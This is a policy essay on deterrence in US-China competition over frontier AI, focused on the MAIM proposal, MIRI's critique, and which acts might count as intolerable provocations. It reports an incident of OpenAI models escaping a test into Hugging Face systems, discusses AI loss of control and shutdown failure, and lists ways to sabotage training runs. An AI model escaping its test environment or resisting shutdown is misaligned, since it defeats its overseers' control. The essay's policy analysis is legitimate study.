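# Deterrence in AI competition between states: defining unacceptable provocations and credible responses

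## Deterrence, red lines and the contest over AI

Deterrence is persuading another state not to do something by making it expect that the harm it would suffer, or the chance of failure, outweighs the gain. Governments and scholars developed the idea mainly around nuclear weapons and the defence of allies. More recently, some writers have proposed applying it to the competition over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. One state would tell another which steps in developing or using such systems it will not tolerate, and how it will respond to them. Most of this writing concerns the United States and China.

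Suppose an intelligence service reports that a leading company in a rival country is about to hand its AI research over to AI systems, which would then design their own successors without human researchers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper to which much of the later debate responds, calls this an intelligence recursion. It gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if they made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The government that receives the report may have months to respond, or much less. It needs to have decided beforehand whether it can tolerate this step, because a threat can influence the rival's choice only if the rival hears it before choosing.

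### Threats and assurances

Alexander George and Richard Smoke, political scientists who studied American attempts at deterrence during the Cold War, defined deterrence in 1974 as persuading an opponent that the costs and risks of a course of action outweigh its benefits. Deterrence by this definition depends on what the opponent believes, so a state with the means and the resolve to respond can still fail to deter an opponent who doubts either.

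Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work shaped nuclear strategy, added a second element to the concept. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) summarises Schelling's version as combining credible threats with assurances, which are believable promises that a state will not be harmed if it stays within the threshold. Threats need assurances because a government that expects punishment whether or not it complies has no reason to comply. If Chinese leaders thought that the United States would sabotage their AI laboratories however cautiously those laboratories behaved, caution would slow their progress and bring them no benefit.

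Schelling also distinguished deterrence from compellence, the use of threats to make a state stop or undo something it is already doing. Warning a state not to begin an intelligence recursion is deterrence, while demanding that it shut down one already under way is compellence. Compellence is usually harder because the target has to back down publicly. Lonergan notes that, on Schelling's account, deterrence has failed once a state has to use force, whereas a state practising compellence may use limited force to press its demand. Russian strategists draw the distinction less sharply and treat deterrence as a continuum that extends through conflict, so a rival may classify the same act differently.

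Threats deter by denial or by punishment. Denial makes the unwanted act likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so that an invasion would stall. Punishment harms the offender elsewhere even if the act succeeds, as economic sanctions do. A state could respond to a rival's AI development with denial, by corrupting the training, or with punishment, by cutting off trade. Strategists often regard denial as steadier and less likely to cause escalation, but it has to make failure close to certain, because the prospect of delay alone may not deter a state pursuing a large prize.

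### Seven conditions, and Taiwan

*Refining MAIM* (2025) provides a checklist of seven conditions for applying these ideas to a particular case. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting the development of smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's technical governance team drew partly on the work of the deterrence scholar Michael Mazarr, and illustrated each condition with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In this example, China is the deterred party and a large-scale attack is the unwanted action. The implicit red line, the point past which an act will draw a response, is the start of such an attack. The threat consists of possible military intervention and severe economic penalties.

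1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line. China cannot invade Taiwan without starting a large-scale attack, so the act and the line nearly coincide. Salami tactics, which are steps so small that no single one justifies a response, strain this condition: years of gradual pressure might achieve part of what an invasion would.
2. The deterrer can monitor the line. An invasion fleet has to assemble in ports that satellites can photograph, and nobody would miss the attack itself.
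3. The deterrer can communicate the line clearly. The United States practises strategic ambiguity, deliberately leaving its response unclear, yet both governments understand that an invasion is the act in question.
4. The deterrer's capability is credible. Beijing has to believe that American forces could fight effectively around Taiwan and that sanctions would hurt.
5. The deterrer's will is credible. Beijing also has to believe that Washington would accept the losses that a war would bring to the United States itself. Ambiguity carries its greatest risk here.
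6. The threatened cost exceeds the potential net gain. War and economic isolation have to look worse to Chinese leaders than control of Taiwan looks good.
7. The deterred party responds to costs and benefits. Perfect rationality is unnecessary. The leaders in Beijing need only weigh consequences when they decide.

An AI project meets these conditions much less well. MIRI sees the first three as the main problem, because AI systems take over research work gradually and a foreign government has to judge their progress from a distance. The sixth is hardly easier to meet if leaders believe that the prize is permanent dominance. MIRI proposes drawing the line earlier, at advanced chip-making or the concentration of computing power, which suits its aim of preventing frontier development altogether. A government that wanted AI development to continue would still have to address the same seven conditions.

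### The parts of a frontier AI project

Whether a state can watch or interfere with a rival's AI project depends on what the project physically consists of. A modern AI model is a neural network, and what it has learned is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers saved as a file. Developers produce the weights in a training run, in which many thousands of specialised chips process data and adjust the numbers step by step. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports that the largest current models took more than ten billion times as much computation as the largest of 2010. It roughly estimates that more than five million chips are working on AI in the United States.

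The chips used to train a model can also run it once it is finished. Since late 2024 developers have improved results by letting models compute for longer before they answer, so chips also matter after training. A data centre that serves ordinary customers could in principle run thousands of automated researchers instead.

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a data centre's hardware. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a directory entry on a site in Inner Mongolia, combines satellite images, company disclosures and chip data with a model of the site's cooling equipment. In November 2026 it estimated that the site held the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, drew 170 megawatts for computing and had cost $6.4 billion. It projected about 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028. A foreign analyst cannot tell from these figures whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer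 customers' questions.

The last column of the table draws mostly on the forms of attack that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

| Part of the project | What a rival can see | How a rival could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales and shipments, less reliably where smugglers are involved | Export controls, tampering at chip factories, cyberattacks that make chips fail more often |
| Data centres | Buildings and cooling plant, by satellite | Cyberattacks on cooling, missile strikes |
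| Power | Power stations and lines | Cyberattacks or strikes on nearby plants |
| Training runs | Little without espionage | Poisoned data, corrupted calculations, insiders |
| Model weights | Nothing from outside | Theft, alteration or deletion, though copies may survive elsewhere |
| Researchers | Publications and hiring | Hacked phones and workplace messages, extortion or recruitment |

The physical parts of an AI project are the easiest for a rival to see, but they reveal the least about the project's purpose. To learn about the rest, the rival needs spies or the other side's consent to inspection. Destroying the physical parts would take a visible act of violence and might leave a copy of the model's weights intact somewhere else.

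### How far apart the United States and China are

In late 2026 the best public American models led the best Chinese ones by a matter of months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lagged behind the best publicly available closed ones. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337 on an index combining several tests, compared with 368 for the overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An American model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November.

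This comparison of open with closed models is only a proxy for the gap between the two countries, and laboratories may have private models that reached the same scores earlier. The gap also varies by skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, at least half a year behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a performance gap of around 3 percent, the smallest on record. A percentage gap in performance can't be converted into months, so that figure neither confirms nor contradicts the others.

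The hardware gap is far wider. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory in 2026 as Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, and expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing per unit of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine, so its lead in total computing output should shrink much less than its lead in memory.

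Chinese companies have made up part of the shortfall by renting American chips in overseas data centres and by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. But according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts the overseas rentals, and American companies have become better at blocking distillation. Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot expects to take a year or longer between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all its foreign computing power.

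These figures suggest that the United States and China have uneven roles in deterrence for now, although most discussions treat each country as both threatening and threatened. As long as American companies lead, a rule against being the first to reach some dangerous level of AI would restrict them before Chinese companies, and China would be more likely to have to enforce it.

### The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

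Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built their proposal around that prospect. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They were arguing partly against an idea from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They object that such a project presumes China would wait quietly for the result.

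*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the first state to build superintelligence could gain a "strategic monopoly". Superintelligence would speed up military research in general, and some of the resulting technology could cancel nuclear deterrence. Sensors might find submarines hidden in the ocean, other systems might locate every mobile missile launcher, and missile defences might stop whatever survived a first strike. A short lead could be enough. If AI systems that improve AI made research ten times faster from the first day, a state that started 93 days before its rival would gain about two and a half years of progress at the old pace before the rival began. A real speedup would probably build more slowly, but the example shows why a three-month gap might not reassure the state behind.

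A state does not need to predict how a rival's superintelligence project will turn out, because either outcome threatens it. If the developers keep control of the AI, their government can dictate terms to everyone else. If they lose control, the AI itself endangers every country. The paper argues that a recursion at full speed would probably end in loss of control, given how unreliable present safeguards are. It also argues that this danger alone would probably not restrain the racing state, since leaders who regard defeat as worse than catastrophe might accept a risk above 10 percent. By comparison, Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

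The paper includes a third possible outcome of an American project, in which the developers keep control and the system is useful but not decisive. Beijing still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation, although the balance of power has barely changed. A government that must act before the result is known cannot tell this case from the other two, and might risk a war to stop a project it could have tolerated.

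The authors still expect states to act. They note that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so while the episodes are good evidence that leaders and thinkers are tempted by preventive attacks, they are weaker evidence that governments carry them out.

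On their account, sabotage is comparatively easy. Spies can break into the phones and workplace messages of most AI companies, insiders can tamper with data or weights, and hackers can quietly spoil a training run. Training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so a poor result may look like bad luck. A state could then openly attack cooling and power systems and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centres. Protection is expensive by comparison. Burying a large data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The project would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders, and to sabotage during the years of construction.

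*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that any state seeking a monopoly on advanced AI must expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished, since one alarmed rival is enough to do so. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and describes it as the default because it needs no treaty. States only have to recognise that their projects are vulnerable and that others have a motive to attack them.

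MIRI accepts the motive behind MAIM but questions whether sabotage would work. The standard precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and it probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. AI developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version, and their chips may be spread over many sites and several owners. If sabotage only delays a project, MAIM fails as deterrence by denial. The threatening state would then have to add punishment by attacking targets unrelated to AI, which is a much more dangerous policy than the name MAIM describes.

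MIRI also asks why there is no visible sign yet of threats or sabotage, apart from export controls. Perhaps no project has come close enough to alarm a rival, or perhaps covert sabotage has passed for ordinary failure. The second explanation does little to support MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge. They waver on whether MAIM already exists, describing it in one place as the current situation of the leading AI powers and in another as a form of deterrence that could emerge. AI projects may well be vulnerable today, but the paper gives little evidence that governments share an expectation that rivals will exploit that vulnerability.

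### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. MAD deters an attack by threatening retaliation, which would come too late to save anyone. MAIM instead relies on prevention, with a state sabotaging a rival's unfinished project before the rival has attacked anyone, because a completed superintelligence might take away the state's power to retaliate at all.

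The change in timing affects what the threatening state has to know. A government with well-protected nuclear forces can wait until it is sure that it has been attacked. Under MAIM it must forecast what a research project will become, and every month of waiting may bring the rival closer to being safe from attack. It could also attack a project that was never going to threaten it, an error with no close counterpart in retaliation. Lonergan doubts for related reasons that states can deter the development of a future superintelligence. They would have to describe a capability that does not yet exist and recognise a tipping point on the way to it. She thinks that deterring particular military uses of AI is more feasible. This is closer to MAD, which deters the use of nuclear weapons.

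The acts threatened under MAIM and nuclear deterrence also differ in scale. Nuclear retaliation is so destructive that its credibility has always been in question, but a government might really order the sabotage of a rival's training run. The threat of sabotage is therefore easier to believe, but also more likely to end in an actual attack, perhaps in repeated attacks if developers keep recovering. Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as an additional vulnerability shared by states that still have nuclear weapons, so a missile strike on a data centre would carry the risks of any strike on a nuclear power's territory.

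Defences can be destabilising in both nuclear and AI deterrence. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, partly because a state that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reach similar understandings not to fortify large AI data centres, since even a rumour of such a project could persuade a rival that it had little time left to act.

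## Which acts by a rival could be called unacceptable

A provocation is an act that a state commits or is responsible for, and that another state treats as grounds for a response. Seven possible provocations recur in American and Chinese writing on AI: a bid for superintelligence, an AI-run cyberattack on critical infrastructure, interference with nuclear forces, theft or mass copying of models, the spread of dangerous capabilities to third parties, reckless testing that lets a system escape control, and sabotage of another state's AI infrastructure.

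### Deterring use or deterring development

Writers disagree most about whether states should try to deter the use of AI or its development. A rule against use forbids harmful acts, such as using AI to shut down a power grid, but lets each state build what it likes, while a rule against development forbids building a system even if it has not yet harmed anyone.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take the first approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, a RAND paper. They want to deter conflicts that AI might fuel, but without disrupting American progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to deter development, and so does MIRI. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, goes further and asks governments to ban superintelligence. Restraint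 on development need not depend on threats, however. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country.

A rule against use is easier to defend in public, because the victim can point to damage and existing law already forbids many harmful uses. Its serious weakness is that a finished superintelligence might leave the victim unable to respond, which is why MAIM relies on prevention. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends largely on how suddenly AI could shift the balance of power.

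In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr predicts that superintelligence will emerge slowly, through "a thousand incremental steps", and will reach some fields long before others. Scientists will still have to validate discoveries, and factories will still need time to make new products. On this view, no state would gain control over the rest in a single moment, so its rivals can wait for a hostile act before responding. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, maintains that automated research could make a short lead decisive. It cites projections that an intelligence recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. Both positions rest on forecasts. Mazarr adds that neither Washington nor Beijing yet behaves as though a decisive moment were close, but concedes that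 this could change if leaders came to believe in one.

### A bid for superintelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues consider a bid for superintelligence intolerable because rivals would lose whether or not the developers kept control of the system. No treaty forbids such a bid, and Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation.

They want to deter an intelligence recursion, which they say most frontier AI companies are planning. Chinese companies discuss it openly too. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post surveying Chinese statements, reports that Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". A government that declared recursion a provocation would be forbidding something that companies on both sides have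 announced as a business goal.

The size of the lead may matter more than the research itself. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that if the United States alone developed superintelligence, China would expect near-total disempowerment, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. But the paper finds no fixed point at which that happens. If Chinese systems stayed nearly as good as American ones, China would probably keep its position. The same American training run could therefore be tolerable to Beijing if Chinese laboratories were three months behind, but alarming if they were two years behind. American chip controls, which aim to slow Chinese AI, would make American development more threatening to Beijing even if American companies changed nothing.

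### Whether pursuing dominance is an act of war

Hendrycks and Khoja write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". They argue that most military advantages harm the weaker side in ways it can bear, whereas sole access to superintelligence would permit complete domination. They add that American promises of peaceful use would not reassure a rival such as Russia. They conclude that threatening to sabotage the project is self-defence.

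In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project "unilateral and coercive". That description is accurate but does not settle the dispute, because a threat can be both coercive and defensive, as the threat of nuclear retaliation is. Supporters and critics of the threat disagree over whether the AI project is already an attack.

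Present international law does not treat a rival's AI training run as grounds for using force. The United Nations Charter forbids the threat or use of force but preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and a training run destroys nothing abroad. Many governments also accept force against an attack that is about to begin, but far fewer accept it against a capability that might support an attack later. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms follow strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They may be right about where norms are heading, but until norms change, most other governments would probably regard a state that sabotaged a civilian data centre as the aggressor.

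The claim also needs the premise that the winner would dominate. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, finds that neither country would gain dominance automatically by building AGI. The state would have to apply the technology to valuable tasks at a cost that compared well with the alternatives, and sometimes this would not work. Stokes identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the United States and China:

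- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the others, at home and abroad

Only new military capabilities resemble the dangers against which states have traditionally claimed self-defence. Rivals already tolerate competition in economic growth and influence over information. A loss of control could hurt the state that built the system as much as anyone else, and the political effects might weaken that state. RAND leaves open when an early lead in AGI would bring lasting economic dominance and when it would bring only temporary gains.

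Stokes's argument about AGI does not fully refute Hendrycks and Khoja, who have superintelligence in mind. A vastly superhuman system might overcome obstacles that a human-level one could not. But a government trying to stop a recursion would have to act near its start. At that point the rival's systems would be closer to AGI and, if Stokes is right, might never bring dominance.

Calling an AI training programme an "act of war" is therefore an overstatement. The phrase is more useful as a warning that a government might see the programme that way if it expected to lose everything.

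### Attacks on infrastructure and nuclear forces

An AI-run cyberattack on critical infrastructure could deprive a large population of electricity, water or hospital care. In 2026, criminals used AI to automate intrusions into water and power systems in several cities, and the attacks were traced through several countries, according to *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to address the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi.

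Existing policy covers cyberattacks on critical infrastructure better than most of the other acts. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have indicated they would be willing to answer a sufficiently destructive attack of this kind with nuclear weapons. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed on a voluntary norm against cyber operations that intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure. Neither the threat nor the norm depends on whether people or AI systems carry out the attack, so a government could use them without writing a special rule for AI.

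AI does change how many attackers there could be and how much a defender can see. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, another CNAS report, recalls that Anthropic caught a hacker, probably Chinese, using its model to run an almost fully automated campaign. Anthropic could see the activity because the model ran on its own service. If an attacker runs a downloaded model on private machines, no company can monitor its use in this way. In June 2026, Remler judged that leading Chinese models could help with single stages of an attack but still needed human guidance for complex ones. He expected that during 2026 they would reach the level of OpenAI's GPT-5, which could complete harder tasks alone. Barry's later estimate of how far Chinese models lag in cyber capabilities implies that the best of them have now passed that level.

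A state might use AI to interfere with a rival's nuclear forces, either by breaking into the networks that carry warnings and launch orders or by locating the weapons the rival expects to survive a first strike. Either could convince a nuclear power that it was about to lose its deterrent. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States included attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among the extreme circumstances that could lead it to consider using nuclear weapons, so breaking into these networks is already close to a declared threshold.

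The agreements between the US and Chinese governments cover how each state should run its own forces, but not interference with the other's. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. jacquesthibs reports that, after Donald Trump met Xi in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

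Finding hidden weapons is much harder to forbid. Pruet and colleagues ask readers to imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and depend on being hard to detect. Before the last one entered service, sensing science would be fifty years beyond the level planners expected at the end of that submarine's life. This is a thought experiment, not a prediction, but it shows how research alone could threaten a deterrent. No law forbids better sonar or a better model of the ocean, and both countries already try to track each other's submarines. A rule would probably have to cover what navies do with the technology, since oceanographers need much of it too.

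### Copying models and passing them on

A state that steals a model's weights gets in one operation what its rival spent billions of dollars to develop, and it can remove the safeguards. A state can also make an imitation of the model by distillation, which means training its own model on a large number of the original's answers. Remler calls the hostile version adversarial distillation and considers it China's most important way around American chip controls. But developers, including American ones, also routinely use distillation to train small models on the answers of their own larger ones.

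Existing rules treat stealing or copying a rival's AI technology mainly as crime and espionage. American law punishes the theft of trade secrets for a foreign government, and in 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged that neither government would steal commercial secrets online to benefit its companies. But international law has no general ban on peacetime spying. Mass copying through a paid account may breach only the provider's terms of service.

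American strategists do not want to give up theft themselves. Stokes advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that the possibility of theft may help keep the peace, because a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A rule that made theft grounds for retaliation would also constrain the United States if China got AGI first, which is when Washington would most want to steal.

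Passing dangerous capabilities to others raises a different concern. A state could give a hacking system to a militia or an ally, or a company could publish a model that anyone can adapt for an attack. Remler stresses the risk of publishing models. Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model at little cost, and the safeguards on Chinese models are often weak already. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, refused harmful hacking requests less than half as often as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Russia, Iran, North Korea and criminal groups could all benefit from published models, which developers cannot recall once people have downloaded them.

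Chinese writers present the same releases as generosity. Zhou Li (周力, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), contrasts China's cheap, open models with the closed, paid ones of leading American companies. Zhou counts a top score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities among the achievements of Chinese open models, a result Remler would see as a reason for alarm. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports Chinese developers' argument that cybersecurity teams can inspect and adapt open models for their own protection. Zhou also notes that the American company Meta released an open-weight model in August 2026.

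International law already covers the extreme cases. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to help others acquire biological weapons, and a 2004 United Nations Security Council resolution forbids them to help non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Neither was written for general-purpose AI models, which can help both vaccine researchers and weapon-makers. A government could plausibly call it unacceptable for a rival to deliberately give a terrorist group an AI system built for attacks. Applying the same label to every release of a capable open model would cover much of the Chinese AI industry and part of the American one.

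### Escaped systems and deliberate sabotage

Reckless testing differs from the other candidates because no one intends the harm. A developer might give a system too much access, or remove its restrictions to find out what it can do, and the system might then break into computers abroad. In the worst case, people might be unable to shut it down. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that, for this reason, an intelligence recursion would alarm even a state's allies.

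Officials and commentators in both countries recognise the danger. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"; Zhong Yan 钟言, 2026), a commentary on Qiushi's website, faulted the United States for paying too little attention to safety. It followed an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) points out that Chinese agents raise similar worries, and that Beijing warns in its own safety framework that AI development may accelerate itself.

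Little law covers the escape of an AI system from its developer's control. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) describes a proposed American statute, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require certain developers to be able to shut their systems down. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. Because the rule applies only to what a state knowingly allows, a government could say that it never foresaw the escape. A threat of retaliation would not prevent an accident, but it might persuade a government to inspect its companies more closely.

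MAIM relies on the threat to sabotage a rival's AI infrastructure, so its supporters cannot condemn all such sabotage. Mazarr would forbid it, and proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. The UN Charter's ban on force covers a missile strike on a data centre, and probably a cyberattack that caused comparable physical damage. It is less clear whether the ban covers an operation that only corrupted a training run.

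Mazarr also recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities, so that sabotage would achieve little. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, say that a rival that hardened its projects while refusing transparency and negotiation would confirm its belligerent intentions. A government that followed Mazarr's advice for its own reassurance could therefore look to its rival as if it were preparing a bid for dominance.

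### Remler's six kinds of risk

Remler's report sorts the dangers of Chinese AI into six categories, each combining a kind of power with a way it reaches the United States. The Chinese Communist Party can use AI systems directly, or benefit as other countries and private users adopt them.

| Kind of power | Direct use by the Chinese state | Worldwide spread of Chinese systems |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic (physical force) | Military modernisation, including cyber operations | Proxy empowerment, as hostile states and groups adapt open models |
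| Cognitive (beliefs and perceptions) | Information control through surveillance, censorship and influence campaigns | Systemic presence, which gives China access to data and spreads the party's ideas |
| Economic and technological | Industrial dominance | Economic leverage over countries that depend on Chinese systems |

Remler wants Washington to judge these risks in absolute terms. A Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign by itself endangers Americans whether or not an American system is better. IAPS takes the opposite approach and gives most weight to the gap between the two countries. The absolute measure suits cyberattacks and weapons, which can do the same damage whoever leads, while the relative one suits fears of domination, which depend on one country being too far behind to resist. A government that confuses the two may treat an ordinary commercial success as a military danger,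 or overlook a dangerous weapon because its maker is behind.

*Red Lines* makes six recommendations, which are for faster assessments of Chinese models, cybersecurity warnings, testing standards for cloud companies, classified testing, monthly meetings with allies and regular public reports. Despite its title, it does not list acts that would trigger retaliation, and several of its categories would make poor red lines. Low prices and industrial policy may harm American interests, but a state could not credibly threaten to meet them with force, and the United States promotes its own AI abroad for similar reasons. Proxy empowerment and military cyber operations come closest to the candidates above.

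### What Beijing regards as provocation

The sharpest political criticism in Qing Yuan's Qiushi essay is of restrictions on technology. Without naming the United States, Qing Yuan accuses "individual countries" of treating AI as a security matter in every respect, repeatedly imposing unilateral export controls and splitting the global supply chain. Qing Yuan also objects to small groups of states that bypass the United Nations. According to the essay, these practices have steadily reduced trust between major powers and obstructed cooperation on military AI. Both Qing Yuan and Zhong Yan call on countries to oppose states putting their own security above that of others.

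American statements give Beijing some grounds for suspicion. Washington justifies its chip controls on military and intelligence grounds, but Remler writes that the most effective policies "degrade China's overall capacity to develop and use AI". A Chinese official who read this would have little reason to believe that cautious behaviour would end the controls. Still, the case for treating chip controls as a provocation that merits retaliation by sabotage or force is weak. The controls slow an industry without destroying anything, a later government can lift them, and China itself restricts exports of rare earths.

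In the essay, Qing Yuan also warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers may take the warning as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy. Qing Yuan asks for firm safety limits, human control and cooperation that starts with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief, but does not ask anyone to slow down.

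Remler regards talk of safety in Chinese policy as a tool of political control. That criticism fits rules requiring chatbots to "reflect socialist core values" much better than it fits a warning about human survival, which would be of little use for censorship. The warning does not show that Beijing would accept limits on its own laboratories, but it gives American negotiators a shared concern to raise.

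Neither Qing Yuan nor Zhong Yan names an American bid for superintelligence as a provocation or threatens a response to one, although MAIM expects China to sabotage such a bid. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Stokes likewise finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's agenda but has not become the guiding aim of China's AI community. China may have intentions it has not disclosed, since public essays reveal little about secret planning. But so far, the evidence that Beijing would treat superintelligence as intolerable comes mainly from American arguments about what a rational rival should fear.

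### Four questions for choosing among the candidates

The literature offers no common test for deciding which of these acts deserve a threat. Four questions can serve as a working one.

1. Is the harm grave and hard to reverse? A response might start a war, so a minor or repairable injury does not justify the risk.
2. Is the act a state's choice? A threat can influence a government's decision, but it has much less effect on an accident or on criminals whom the government does not control.
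3. Can others tell the act apart from ordinary activity? If they cannot, the target does not know how to comply, and the threatening state may punish harmless work.
4. Would the threatening state accept the same rule for itself? If not, the rival will see the rule as an attempt to preserve an advantage.

| Candidate | Grave and hard to reverse? | A state's choice? | Distinct from ordinary activity? | Same rule for oneself? |
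|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid for superintelligence | Potentially the gravest, but the outcome is disputed | Partly; companies lead, and governments can fund or stop them | Poorly; it resembles commercial research | Doubtful, especially for the country in the lead |
| AI-run attack on infrastructure | Yes, if it cuts off essential services for long | Yes, when a government orders it | Yes, once damage occurs | Largely, in peacetime |
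| Interference with nuclear forces | Yes | Yes | Intrusion into command networks, yes; submarine research, no | Plausible for command networks, unlikely for tracking submarines |
| Theft or mass copying of models | Hard to reverse; gravity depends on the model | Often for theft, less often for copying | Theft, yes, if discovered; copying can look like heavy customer use | No, if Washington follows Stokes's advice |
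| Passing on dangerous capabilities | Irreversible; gravity depends on the capability | Yes for a covert transfer; companies usually decide on publication | Arming a terrorist group, yes; open release, no | Plausible for covert transfers, not for all open models |
| Reckless testing | Possibly catastrophic, usually limited | Rarely; the government chooses only how strictly to regulate | Often only after an escape | Uncertain; companies in both countries would face limits |
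| Sabotage of AI infrastructure | A strike could start a war; developers can often repair a spoiled training run | Yes | A strike, yes; a spoiled training run can look like bad luck | Yes under Mazarr's proposal, no under MAIM |

Destructive attacks on infrastructure, intrusions into nuclear command networks and physical strikes on data centres do best on the four questions. All three are uses of force or close to it, and governments already have rules and threats that cover much of what they involve. A bid for superintelligence may cause the greatest harm but does poorly on the other three questions. A government that still wanted to deter one would have to name a narrower activity, such as fully automated AI research, and apply the same limit to its own companies. Shared safety rules are a more promising response to reckless testing than threats, since neither government wants an accident.

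A state that reserves the right to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence cannot consistently call all sabotage of AI projects intolerable. It would have to say when sabotage is legitimate, and accept that the rival could use the same exception to justify sabotaging the first state's laboratories.

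## What a threshold can measure

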